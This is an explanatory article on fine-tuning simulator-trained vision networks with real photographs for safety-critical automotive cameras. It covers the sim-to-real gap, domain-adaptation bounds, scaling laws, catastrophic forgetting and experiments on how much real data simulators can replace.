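# Fine-tuning vision networks on real images after simulator training, and what it means for safety testing

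## How simulator training, fine-tuning on real images and safety testing fit together

Developers fine-tune vision networks on real images after simulator training when labelled photographs are scarce. They use this method for products whose errors can hurt people, such as cars that brake by themselves or cabin cameras that detect drowsy drivers. These products rely on a deep neural network (DNN), which computes an answer from an image's pixels using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights using example images labelled with the right answer. Developers render most of the examples from 3D models, continue training on a smaller set of photographs, and then test the network on other photographs. In *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) describe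 this as a growing practice and attribute it to the cost of collecting and labelling real images. Rendered images differ from photographs, and this sim-to-real gap can make the network less accurate, the tests less reliable, or both.

### One camera, five steps

IEE Sensing, an automotive supplier in Luxembourg, develops cameras that judge which way a driver's head points. Fahmy and colleagues trained networks for this task with nine possible answers, among them "straight", "turned left" and "reclined". The work runs like this:

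1. Engineers render images. One of IEE's simulators has 23 parameters, including three head angles, the position and colour of a lamp, and the person's age. An engineer (or a script) picks the values and the software draws the picture in 100 seconds. Since the head angles went in as numbers, the label "turned left" follows from them and nobody has to look at the image.
2. They train the network on the rendered images until they judge it accurate on rendered images that it has not met before.
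3. They fine-tune it, which means that they continue the training with photographs of real people. These need labels too. Fahmy and colleagues took theirs from a public dataset in which people turned their heads in front of a Kinect motion sensor and software computed the angles.
4. They test the network on a held-out real test set: photographs that played no part in training or in choosing between versions of the network. The people in it should be new as well, or the network may score well by having learned one face. Fahmy and colleagues found only two people in the dataset who sat close enough to the camera, so they trained on one and tested on the other. (The networks got about half of those test photographs right, against more than 85% of rendered ones.)
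5. They examine the failures. For a network that picks a class, a failure is a wrong class. For one that outputs a number, it is an error above a limit that a domain expert sets, for example an average of 4 pixels when the task is to locate points on a face. Engineers look through the failed photographs for something they share, say a head turned past a certain angle with a shadow across the face. Such a condition is a hazard-triggering event.

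### Why render images, and why photographs remain necessary

Labelling real images by hand is slow. For *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), annotators outlined the objects in 5,000 street photographs at an average of more than 1.5 hours per image, or more than 7,500 hours in total. In *Playing for Data* (2016), researchers intercepted the drawing commands of the game Grand Theft Auto V and labelled 25,000 images in 49 hours, about seven seconds each. The gap has since narrowed. *LABELMAKER* (2023) points to pretrained models that outline objects with almost no clicks, so that a person only has to name them. Rendering also costs money, an average of $0.67 per image for the photorealistic indoor scenes of *Hypersim* (2020).

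Cheap outlines do not help much with labelling head angle, which is hard to judge by eye from a photograph. Annotators also have to guess the position of hidden facial landmarks (fixed points such as the corners of the mouth), and *Synthetic Data in Human Analysis* (2022) reports that these hand-placed landmarks are often inaccurate. A renderer projects the exact 3D point into the image. For both head angles and landmarks, simulator labels are more accurate as well as cheaper.

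Some scenes are also too dangerous to stage for a photograph, such as a driver falling asleep on a motorway. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, add that road tests expose other road users to the failures engineers are looking for, and that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers. In a simulator, engineers can produce a rare scene as easily as an ordinary one and repeat it exactly.

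The usual reason for using photographs as well as simulator images, also given by Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, is that no simulator has perfect fidelity. This is a stronger reason for testing on photographs than for training on them. In *Fake it till you make it*, Wood, Baltrušaitis and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 100,000 rendered faces and no photographs. It located facial landmarks with a mean error of 3.09% of the distance between the outer corners of the eyes, compared with 3.37% for the same network design trained on real photographs. So a good enough simulator can replace real training images, at least for faces and after a large investment (Wood and colleagues built their face model from 3D scans of 511 people). But they could only show this by testing on photographs.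 A developer may be able to skip training on real images (step 3), but without testing on them (step 4) there would be no evidence that skipping it was all right.

### What fine-tuning does to the network

Training reduces a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's answers lie from the labels, averaged over the training images. Write $\theta$ for all the weights together. One training step is

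$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

where the gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the weights move the other way. Simulator training repeats this step with a loss $L_s$ computed on rendered images and arrives at weights $\theta_s$. Fine-tuning starts from $\theta_s$, replaces $L_s$ with a loss $L_r$ computed on photographs, and carries on. After the switch the rendered images no longer affect the weights. Whatever the network gained from them survives only to the extent that the new steps leave it in place.

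Engineers therefore take precautions when they fine-tune a network. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists using a smaller learning rate than in the first training and freezing some layers, which means holding their weights fixed. (A layer is one stage of the network's processing; early layers respond to local patterns of pixels, and the last ones turn the result into an answer.) Another precaution is to stop training once performance on photographs outside the training set no longer improves. Engineers who use those photographs to decide when to stop are using them to choose the network, so they can't also use them to test it. For this reason, *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* (2024), which fine-tuned a detector of cardboard boxes for a robot arm, split its real images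 three ways: 60% for training, 20% for choices such as when to stop, and 20% for testing.

Lee and colleagues found that the best layers to tune depend on how the new images differ from the old ones, and that the common practice of tuning the last few is often the wrong choice. They tuned one block of layers at a time and compared the result with tuning every layer. When the images differed in their pixels (blur, noise, lighting), tuning the first layers worked best. On medical images from different hospitals, tuning only the earliest layer gave an accuracy of 95.6%, against 92.3% for tuning all of them. On satellite images from different regions, where buildings change shape and spacing, tuning the last three layers worked best, with 44.9% against 38.9%. If a simulator gets the light and sensor noise wrong but the geometry right, the early layers would probably matter most. This is an extrapolation,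 since none of the datasets in these experiments pairs simulator images with photographs.

Sequential training, with simulator images first and photographs alone afterwards, has an alternative in mixed training, which uses both at once. *HyperSim* (2026), a robotics framework (and not the indoor dataset of nearly the same name), puts the mixture into one formula:

$$L = \alpha L_s + (1-\alpha) L_r$$

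Here $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the probability that the next training example comes from the simulator. As long as $\alpha$ stays above 0, forgetting the simulator images raises the training loss, which is not true during the fine-tuning stage of sequential training. In robotics, mixed training has tended to do better. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) reports success rates of 0.925 for mixed against 0.77 for sequential training on a nut-assembly task, 0.495 against 0.215 on clearing away a mug, and 0.26 against 0.225 on hanging one up. *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (2025) also favours mixing, and reports that further fine-tuning on real data alone brought no consistent gain. These networks output movements rather than classes, so the margins may not apply to a head-pose camera.

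In practice, the two forms overlap. The "fine-tuning" set for one of the head-pose networks held 21,976 images, of which only 476 (about 2%) were photographs. The phrase "fine-tuned on real images" applies equally to this set and to one with no rendered images.

### Where the gap in the images comes from

Researchers usually divide the gap between simulated and real images into appearance and content. *Bridging the Sim2Real gap with CARE* (2023) defines the appearance gap as the difference between images that share the same label. For example, a real head and a rendered head look different even when both are turned left. The content gap is the difference in what the scenes contain and how often. *CARLA2Real* (2024) includes the position, scale, geometry and frequency of objects in the content gap.

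Part of the appearance gap comes from the camera. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, note that simulators built for speed often assume an ideal pinhole camera, without lens flare, colour fringes or the distortion caused by a sensor reading out its rows one after another. Many simulators also add random sensor noise of constant strength, while a real sensor's noise varies with temperature, light and motion. This difference probably matters for a cabin camera at dusk.

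Simulators can leave out some content entirely and produce other content in the wrong proportions. The face renderer of Wood and colleagues could not produce clothes with low necklines or the wrinkles that come with certain expressions, with any choice of parameters. Fahmy and colleagues observed in their 2020 paper that UnityEyes, an eye-region simulator that IEE used for gaze detection, produced very few images with the head turned to either end of its range, where one eye almost disappears from view.

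Labels can also differ between rendered and real images, which is easy to overlook because both sets look correct. Rendered landmarks along the jaw follow the 3D bone line, while human annotators follow the visible outline of the face. Wood and colleagues corrected for this with a small second network fitted to human-made labels. Without that network, the landmark error rose from 3.09% to 5.61%, whereas removing all hair and clothing from the rendered people raised it only to 3.36%. A good part of the "gap" a developer measures may therefore be a harmless difference in labelling conventions.

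### Three uses of a simulator, and what a safety test must answer

Developers use simulators to train a network, to test it, and to explain its failures, and an inaccurate simulator causes a different problem in each case. Training on one produces a worse network, but a test on photographs will reveal this. To explain failures, Fahmy and colleagues (2022) searched for simulator settings that reproduce failures seen on photographs, aiming to produce statements such as "head turned by more than 60 degrees with the light above 45 degrees". An inaccurate simulator may lead to a wrong statement, but engineers can check it against the photographs.

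Simulator errors are more dangerous in testing than in training, because there may be no later step to catch them. Test engineers often use a search algorithm to vary the simulator's parameters until the network fails. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) stresses that the value of the failures found this way depends heavily on the simulator's fidelity. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of wrong test result. A false alarm is a failure in simulation that does not occur in reality, and it leads engineers to try to fix a problem that comes from the simulator. False confidence is a pass in simulation where the real system would fail. The risk exists both in open-loop tests, which feed the network fixed images, and in closed-loop tests, where the system's own actions change what the camera records next.

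Equal average scores in simulation and on real images do not rule out false alarms or false confidence. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, a difference between the two environments, from the performance gap, the difference between a system's scores in them. Suppose a network fails on ten of 100 scenes in simulation and on ten different scenes when engineers restage all 100 with a real camera. It scores 90% both times, so the performance gap is zero, but the simulation produced ten false alarms and ten cases of false confidence.

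A safety test has to establish how often the network fails, under which conditions, and with what consequences. The standard metrics measure how often it fails. Accuracy is the share of test images that the network gets right. Intersection over union, used for networks that mark out regions, is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. For networks that detect objects, precision is the share of reported objects that are actually in the image, and recall is the share of objects in the image that the network reports. Average precision is the average of precision over all levels of recall.

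A network's average accuracy depends on the mix of conditions in the test set. If a fraction $p_c$ of the images shows condition $c$ and the network has accuracy $a_c$ on them, its overall accuracy is $\sum_c p_c a_c$. A network that is right 98% of the time on ordinary poses and 50% of the time on sharply turned heads scores about 97% if turned heads make up 2% of the test set, and about 88% if they make up 20%. In both cases, it is right only half the time when a driver turns to look over her shoulder. This is why safety engineers want a list of the specific events that can trigger a hazard and an estimate of how often drivers will encounter them.

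None of these metrics measures the consequences of an error. Accuracy gives the same weight to mistaking "turned top-left" for "turned left" as to mistaking "reclined" for "straight", though only the second mistake is likely to keep a drowsiness alarm from sounding. How serious that is depends on the rest of the car, for instance on whether a second sensor would detect the drowsiness.

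## Theory: what simulator training carries over and what fine-tuning changes

Before paying for real photographs, a developer would like to know how well a simulator-trained network will do on them and how much of the simulator training will survive fine-tuning. Researchers have proved results on both questions, mostly for models far simpler than the networks in cars. The proofs rarely give numbers a safety engineer could use, but they show which quantities matter and which of them a developer can measure.

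### A limit on the error on real images

When will a classifier that learned from one distribution of examples work on another? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, answered with an upper limit on the error. Let $e_s(h)$ be the share of simulator images that a network $h$ gets wrong, and $e_r(h)$ the share of real images. Then

$$e_r(h) \le e_s(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{div} + \lambda$$

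The divergence, div, depends on how often two networks of the same design disagree with each other on simulator images and on real ones. It is twice the largest difference between those two rates that any pair can produce. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest total error (simulator plus real) that any single network of that design can reach. It is large when the simulator and real labels follow different conventions, as with the jaw landmarks of Wood and colleagues.

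The proof compares $h$ with the best joint network, $h^*$. On a photograph, $h$ is wrong only if $h^*$ is also wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½ div higher on photographs than on simulator images, and on simulator images they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound.

Ben-David and colleagues assume two classes, independent draws from two fixed distributions, and models with a finite VC dimension $V$, which measures how many different labellings the models can fit. Their full theorem estimates the divergence from $u$ unlabelled images of each kind, and adds a term for the uncertainty of that estimate:

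$$4\sqrt{\frac{2V\log(2u)+\log(2/\delta)}{u}}$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails.

For deep networks, every term except the simulator error is either hard to measure or too large to be useful. Measuring $\lambda$ takes labelled photographs, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of those would not need the simulator-trained classifier. Computing the exact divergence requires an infeasible search over all pairs of networks. The usual substitute is to train a classifier to tell simulator images from real ones, but this underestimates the divergence, so it does not give a safe limit. If a network of the same design learns to separate the two kinds of image perfectly, which seems likely for most simulators, even this underestimate is 2 and the bound allows an error of 100%. With $V$ at one million, which is low for a modern network, getting the uncertainty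 term below 1 would take roughly 670 million unlabelled images of each kind.

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 bounds of this type and found that none of the papers proposing them had computed the whole bound. They then computed four, on digit images and on X-rays. All four came out above 1, so they set no limit. Using part of the training data to choose the starting point of the calculation made some of them informative. But the tightest of these assumes overlap, meaning that every image that can occur in use must also have some chance of occurring in training. A simulator that cannot produce certain wrinkles or necklines breaks this assumption.

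The bound is more useful for calculating a minimum for ½ div + $\lambda$ from measured error rates. If a network is wrong on 15% of simulator images and 50% of real ones, roughly like the head-pose networks of Fahmy and colleagues, the two terms must add up to at least 35 percentage points (ignoring sampling error), and further simulator training reduces neither term.

The bound does not explain why fine-tuning works. It covers every network of the given design, including a fine-tuned one, but fine-tuning often raises the simulator error while lowering the real error. When this happens, the bound becomes looser even though the network performs better on real images.

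A second theorem by Ben-David and colleagues covers mixed training, so it is more relevant here. As in the *HyperSim* formula, the network minimises a weighted average of its errors on simulator and real images, with weight $w$ on the real ones. If $A$ is the total gap (½ div plus $\lambda$, plus the uncertainty term), then with more than about $V/A^2$ real images the best weight is $w=1$, and using simulator images makes the bound worse even if the supply is unlimited. In their worked case, with $V=1{,}601$ and $A=0.715$, the switch comes at about 3,130 labelled target examples. They checked the pattern on Amazon product reviews. The bound estimated the error poorly, but the weight that minimised the bound also gave a low measured error. That is encouraging for the theory, but the test used linear classifiers on word counts rather than vision networks.

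Developers with many unlabelled photographs can also estimate, without labels from the new domain, how well a network performs under a shift. *ODD* (2025) belongs to a line of work on such estimates.

### How far more simulator images can go

Rendering more images is the obvious way to improve a simulator-trained network, and at some point it stops paying off. Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021), in *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, looked for that point. They rendered cluttered scenes from 172 3D models and trained networks of a standard type, ResNets, on 1,000 to 64,000 of the images. They then fine-tuned all layers on small sets of photographs: about 12,000 for classifying images, 1,000 for detecting objects and 200 for outlining regions. For most combinations of tasks, the error on new photographs closely followed

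$$\text{error} \approx D\,n^{-\alpha} + C$$

where $n$ is the number of simulator images. $D$ sets the size of the part of the error that more rendering can remove, and $\alpha$ sets how fast it shrinks. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the mixing probability in the *HyperSim* formula.) Mikami and colleagues call $C$ the transfer gap. It is the error that remains after fine-tuning on a fixed set of photographs, however many simulator images came before.

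Take invented values of $D=1$, $\alpha=0.3$ and $C=0.10$:

| Simulator images | Error after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.226 |
| 100,000 | 0.132 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.108 |

The first hundredfold increase in simulated images reduces the error by more than nine percentage points, and the second by less than two and a half. At 100 seconds per image, the speed of the IEE simulator, one machine takes 116 days to render 100,000 images and almost 32 years to render ten million. If the product needs an error of 5%, rendering more images cannot achieve it with this simulator and these photographs.

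A developer can estimate $C$ by training networks on varying numbers of simulator images, fine-tuning each on the same photographs, and fitting the curve to the results. The fit can be difficult. Mikami and colleagues had trouble separating $D$ from $\alpha$, so they fixed $D$ at 0.48 throughout.

In Mikami and colleagues' experiments, $C$ fell with larger networks, with several objects per scene instead of one, and with randomised lighting and backgrounds. Adding surface textures to the objects did not help. They suspect that the networks learned to recognise objects by texture instead of shape, a shortcut that fails on photographs. The effect of image variety on $\alpha$ is less clear. Mikami and colleagues write that more varied images slow convergence. *Scaling Law of Sim2Real Transfer Learning in Expanding Computational Materials Databases* (2024), which applies the same law to predicting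 material properties, summarises their result as an increase in $\alpha$, which would mean faster convergence.

More photographs also lower $C$. With $m$ for the number of real images, the full law is

$$\text{error} \approx \delta\,(\gamma + n^{-\alpha})\,m^{-\beta}$$

so both $D=\delta m^{-\beta}$ and $C=\delta\gamma m^{-\beta}$ shrink as $m$ grows. Suppose $\beta=0.5$ in the invented example. Four times as many photographs then halve both, and the error with only 1,000 simulator images is 0.113, close to what ten million achieved with the original photographs. How this exchange works out in practice is a matter for training experiments. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) points the other way: across several image datasets, the amount of pre-training data had the largest effect and the amount of fine-tuning data a modest one. But that law describes visual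 transfer in general, so it does not show how large $C$ is for a particular simulator.

The experiments behind the Mikami law used only ResNets and at most 1.28 million simulator images. The proof assumes a two-layer network, the same type of task in simulator training and fine-tuning, and a penalty that keeps the weights near their starting values. The error in the formula is an average over photographs from the same collection as the fine-tuning set, so the law does not cover conditions missing from that collection.

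The law multiplies the simulator part by the real part because Mikami and colleagues let fine-tuning change every layer, so enough photographs can correct any mistake that came from the simulator. Earlier theory assumed that developers freeze part of the network, which gives a sum of the form $A_1 n^{-1/2} + A_2 m^{-1/2}$ instead. The first term does not depend on the photographs, so mistakes in the frozen layers remain. This is a good argument against freezing layers, though there is also an argument for it.

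### Why updating every layer can do harm elsewhere

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) studies a two-layer linear model, $f(x)=v^{\top}Bx$. The first layer, $B$, turns the image $x$ into features, and the last layer, $v$, turns the features into an answer. The gradient for $B$ is a combination of the fine-tuning images, so if those images never vary in some direction, fine-tuning doesn't change the features in that direction, while it does change the other features and the last layer.

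A small invented example shows why this is a problem. Suppose an image consists of two numbers: $x_1$, a cue present in the photographs, and $x_2$, a cue that appears only on sharply turned heads. The photographs contain no such heads, so their $x_2$ is always 0. The right answer is $2x_1+2x_2$. Simulator training has produced one good feature, $x_1+x_2$, but the last layer multiplies it by 1 when it should multiply it by 2.

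- Training only the last layer raises the multiplier to 2. The network is now right on everything, turned heads included.
- Training both layers together in very small steps splits the correction between them. The multiplier rises to $\sqrt2$ and the feature becomes $\sqrt2\,x_1+x_2$, so the output is $2x_1+1.41x_2$. The network is perfect on the photographs and about 30% too low on the cue for turned heads.

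Training the last layer first helps, because once the multiplier is 2, the error on the photographs is zero and no gradient remains to distort the feature. Early stopping does not help, because the multiplier never gets near 2 when all the layers are trained together.

For the general linear case, Kumar and colleagues proved a lower limit on $L$, the mean squared error on images that vary in directions the fine-tuning images lack. At every moment of fine-tuning,

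$$\sqrt{L} \ge \sqrt{\sigma}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2}-\epsilon\right)$$

$\varphi$ measures how far the last layer starts from the correct one, and $\epsilon$ measures how far the pretrained features are from ideal. The angle $\theta$ describes how much those features depend on the missing directions. $k$ is the number of features, $w_\star$ is the correct solution, and $\sigma$ is the strength of the new images in their weakest direction. The limit is positive only when the features are good and the last layer starts badly.

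Kumar and colleagues start the last layer from random values, as developers do when the new task has different classes. But a head-pose network whose nine classes stay the same can keep the last layer it learned in the simulator. Its $\varphi$ should be smaller, which makes the theorem's lower bound on the damage smaller too, perhaps zero. Developers who replace the last layer therefore have the most to gain from training it first.

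Kumar and colleagues also ran real networks on ten shifts, for example from satellite images of North America to images of Africa and Europe. The average accuracies were:

| What they updated | Images like the fine-tuning set | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer first, then all | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning had an unfair advantage because it was stopped at the best moment for the shifted images, yet it reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for training the last layer alone. The practical result is therefore solid for these datasets, but the explanation has weaker support. On one animal dataset, the features of familiar images moved only about 13% further than those of shifted images, a much smaller contrast than in the linear model.

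The harm from updating all layers also depends on the theorem's conditions. On CIFAR-10.1, a near-copy of the fine-tuning data, updating all layers scored 92.3%, while updating only the last layer scored 82.7%. Updating all layers could also score higher with a weaker pretrained network. None of the ten shifts involved simulator training, and a low-fidelity simulator may well produce features not worth protecting.

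Later tests on vision models give partly different results. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) includes results for CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned images from the web. Ordinary fine-tuning on the ImageNet photo collection raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 68.35% to 81.30%, but lowered its average accuracy on three shifted versions from 62.60% to 60.43%. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are hard for classifiers, fell from 50.1% to 36.6%. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning raised accuracy to 82.5% on ImageNet and to an average of 66.6% on the shifted versions, but accuracy on ImageNet-A was still below its original level, at 47.6%.

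*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) found no such trade-off. They fine-tuned a vision transformer (a newer design than ResNet) on one style of image from DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches and paintings of the same objects, and tested it on the other styles. Accuracy on the unfamiliar styles closely tracked accuracy on the familiar one. This conflicts with Kumar and colleagues' results less than it seems to, because they also saw the two accuracies move together on DomainNet. Training only the last layer beat full fine-tuning on both the familiar style (89.4% against 84.5%) and the others (79.7% against 55.5%). Still, a developer cannot assume that either method will be more robust for a given network, and has to measure robustness on shifted images.

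### Forgetting, and keeping some simulator images

Fine-tuning can also make a network worse at the images it first learned from, which is called catastrophic forgetting. When a network trains on simulator images first and real images afterward, the situations most at risk are those that appeared only in the simulator, because the real images include no examples of them to counteract harmful changes to the weights.

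*Frozen in Time* (Mian, Cranmer and colleagues, 2026) measured forgetting with fluid flow instead of photographs. The team fine-tuned a large physics model first on simulated flow around a cylinder, then on laboratory measurements of the same kind of flow. The second stage raised the error on simulated flow from 0.045 to 0.377, about eightfold, and the model lost most of the skill within the first 20 passes through the data. When simulated flow made up 1% of the second-stage data, that error stayed below 0.13 and the model still learned the real flow.

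Forgetting also varied widely between tasks. In the earlier stage, when the model first learned the simulated cylinder, its error rose 35-fold on one old task and only 7% on another. Error tended to rise most on old tasks where the field changed a lot from one frame to the next, and on those where the model used internal features similar to the ones it used for the new task. If this holds for images, making simulated images closely resemble the camera's does not protect against forgetting and may make it worse.

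Image and robot models also forget earlier training, with exceptions. In *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025), a network that labels the regions of a street scene forgot its first set of conditions when fine-tuned on a second. Joint training on both sets avoided this and performed very slightly better than a separate network for each. *RECALL* (2026) covers robot models that take camera images and everyday-language instructions and output movements. Fine-tuning on new data alone made them fail at tasks they had already mastered, while mixing the old data back in kept success on those tasks at 95.6%. However, *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting* (2025) reports that YOLOv8, a common object detector, learned to detect fruit with minimal loss on its original everyday objects, without any precaution against forgetting. Forgetting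 is therefore worth testing for, and a developer with a simulator can do this easily by rerunning the old simulator test set.

The simplest remedy for forgetting is replay, which turns sequential training into mixed training by keeping some simulator images in the fine-tuning set. In the street-scene experiments, however, replay with artificially generated images caused more forgetting than plain fine-tuning did, because both the images and the labels, which the earlier network produced, contained errors. Simulator images should be less prone to this problem, since their labels are correct by construction.

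Other remedies, several of which *Proxy-FDA* (2025) reviews, work on the network itself. One is to train the last layer first. Another is to add a penalty for moving away from the simulator-trained weights, so that fine-tuning minimises

$$L_r(\theta) + \mu\,\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2$$

with $\mu$ setting how strongly the old weights pull. A third is to combine the networks from before and after fine-tuning, as in the CLIP results above. These methods need no old images, but they protect the old weights in general. Replay lets engineers choose which situations to protect. For rare hazards they would have to choose deliberately, because a random 1% of the simulator images will contain very few of them.

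### Hazards that the photographs do not contain

Suppose the simulator images include sharply turned heads in deep shadow and the photographs include none. A low average error offers little protection here, because an average depends on the mix of conditions. A network with an average error of 5% could fail every time on a hazard that makes up 1% of the images.

According to the mixing theorem of Ben-David and colleagues, the best weight on simulator images is zero when ordinary photographs are plentiful and the target is the average image. But the real training set has no examples of the hazard, which is shadowed, turned heads, so when that is the target, all the weight should go on the simulator images. A developer who chooses the mix by average accuracy on photographs may therefore discard the only training images that show the hazard.

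Fine-tuning on those photographs can also make the network worse at handling the hazard while its score on real images rises, as in the example with two cues. A held-out test set from the same collection will not reveal this, since it lacks the hazard too. Engineers can test the network on simulator images of the hazard before and after fine-tuning, and a drop in accuracy is a clear warning. If accuracy does not drop, that is weaker evidence, because it only shows that the network still handles the simulated hazard. Whether it handles the real one depends on the sim-to-real gap for that hazard, which nobody can measure without photographs of it.

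If the simulator images also lack the hazard, there is no knowledge of it for fine-tuning to preserve. Some developers train a network so that its features can't be used to tell whether an image came from the simulator or a camera, which reduces the divergence in the bound. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that making two sets of inputs look alike cannot create labels where the source holds no information. Someone has to think of the hazard first, then render it or stage it in front of a camera.

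## Training experiments: how much real data is needed

Theory does not determine how many photographs a given number of simulator images can replace. Developers can measure this by training the same network on different mixes of the two and testing each version on new photographs. Researchers have done this mainly with road-scene detectors, networks that draw a box around each car or pedestrian. They estimate that simulator images can replace anywhere from none to about 70% of the photographs.

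Part of that spread comes from how the teams set up their experiments. Some keep the total number of training images fixed and replace photographs with simulator images, to test which kind helps the network more. Others keep all their photographs and add simulator images, to test whether the extra images help. Adding simulator images can improve the network even if each one helps less than another photograph would.

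### How many photographs a simulator can save

An early systematic attempt came from Nowruzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2019), in *How much real data do we actually need*. They took three sets of road photographs and three sets of simulator images, with 13,000 training images in each, and trained a small detector suited to a car's onboard computer. It started from random weights, so everything it learned came from these images. Cutting the photographs to 1,300 lowered precision and recall for both cars and people in all three sets. The team then brought in simulator images, either mixed with the photographs or as a first stage before fine-tuning. These are the results for photographs from two European street datasets, KITTI and Cityscapes, and images from Synscapes, a simulated dataset built to resemble Cityscapes:

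| Training images | Car precision | Car recall | Person precision | Person recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 photographs | 0.624 | 0.364 | 0.390 | 0.121 |
| 1,300 photographs | 0.578 | 0.311 | 0.333 | 0.085 |
| 1,300 photographs mixed with Synscapes | 0.569 | 0.297 | 0.394 | 0.166 |
| Synscapes first, then 1,300 photographs | 0.609 | 0.375 | 0.349 | 0.179 |

(The recalls are low because they average over a range of settings, some of them very strict, for how well a box must fit and how confident the network must be.)

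Training on Synscapes and then on a tenth of the photographs gave higher recall but somewhat lower precision than training on all 13,000 photographs. Recall improved most for people, probably because Synscapes has about eleven people per image and the photographs have about one. Training first on a poorer simulator could make the detector worse. CARLA is an open-source driving simulator with few pedestrian models. A detector trained on CARLA images and fine-tuned on photographs from the American dataset BDD100k had a precision of 0.213 for people, compared with 0.253 when trained on the 1,300 photographs alone.

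Burdorf, Plum and Hasenklever (2022), in *Reducing the Amount of Real World Data for Object Detector Training*, turned such comparisons into an estimate of photographs saved. They combined up to 2,727 Cityscapes photographs with up to 25,000 Synscapes images and trained a larger detector, YOLOv3, five times on each mix. Their score was mean average precision (mAP), the average precision averaged over all classes. For each share of photographs they tried ten dataset sizes and fitted a power law to the error. (Unlike the scaling law, theirs has no transfer gap, which is reasonable here because the photographs grow in number along with the simulator images.) From the curve they read off how many photographs a mix must contain to match a detector trained on all 2,727:

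| Share of photographs in the mix | All classes | Cars | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 908 | 1,744 | 538 |
| 10% | 778 | 1,844 | 778 |
| 20% | 1,137 | 2,337 | 1,122 |
| 50% | 1,214 | 2,337 | 1,607 |

The 70% saving that Burdorf and colleagues report corresponds to the 778 under "all classes", and it averages over classes with very different results. At a 10% share, replacing each photograph takes about 3.6 simulator images for detecting people and about 19 for detecting cars. Cityscapes already has plenty of cars, so adding more helps little. The 1,744 for cars is also an extrapolation, since that mix would need about 33,000 Synscapes images and only 25,000 exist.

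Bavirisetti, Brobak and colleagues found a more modest benefit from adding simulator images to a fixed set of photographs in *Simulated RGB and LiDAR Image based Training of Object Detection Models*. A YOLOv5 detector trained on 2,000 KITTI photographs scored 0.592 on a stricter version of mAP. Training it on 6,000 CARLA images before the photographs raised the score to 0.644, while training on 6,000 photographs without CARLA gave 0.703. Based on one reported run of each, the simulator images raised the score a little under half as much as 4,000 more photographs did.

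In one recent experiment the simulator saved nothing. Hutter-Mironovova (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Fruit Detection Using Synthetic Data*, trained a YOLOv8 detector to find seven kinds of fruit for a robot cell. One test set had 100 photographs of plastic fruit against the same background as in training, and the other had 100 photographs of real fruit against a new background. The mAP scores were:

| Training images | Plastic fruit, same background | Real fruit, new background |
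|---|---|---|
| 50 photographs | 0.978 | 0.748 |
| 100 photographs | 0.983 | 0.703 |
| 1,000 simulator images | 0.626 | 0.565 |
| 5,000 simulator images | 0.656 | 0.510 |
| 1,000 simulator images and 50 photographs | 0.974 | 0.747 |
| 5,000 simulator images and 50 photographs | 0.975 | 0.737 |
| 1,000 simulator images and 100 photographs | 0.983 | 0.743 |
| 5,000 simulator images and 100 photographs | 0.984 | 0.680 |

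On both tests, 50 photographs alone did at least as well as 50 photographs with simulator images, so the scores don't support Hutter-Mironovova's conclusion that simulator images can substantially reduce the need for labelled photographs. Scores on plastic fruit had hardly any room to improve. Scores on real fruit had plenty, but simulator images helped only once, when adding 1,000 of them raised the score of the detector trained on 100 photographs from 0.703 to 0.743. That was still lower than the score with 50 photographs alone. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 simulator images lowered the score on real fruit every time. With 100 test photographs and no repeated runs, a one-point difference isn't meaningful, but a large benefit would have been visible.

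Fifty photographs were probably enough because the detector had already trained on COCO, a large collection of photographs of everyday objects. Switching to a newer detector, YOLO26, raised the score on real fruit to 0.804 with 50 photographs and no simulator images, a bigger improvement than any mix of photographs and simulator images achieved.

### Sequential or mixed training

Nowruzi and colleagues concluded that training on simulator images and then on photographs (sequential training) is better than training on both together (mixed training), and their recall results consistently support this. They compared the two methods for 27 combinations of simulator, photograph set and share of real data (10%, 5% or 2.5%). Sequential training gave higher recall for cars in 26 combinations and for people in 23, but lower precision for people in 19. In 26 combinations, mixed training gave lower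 recall for cars than training on the same photographs alone.

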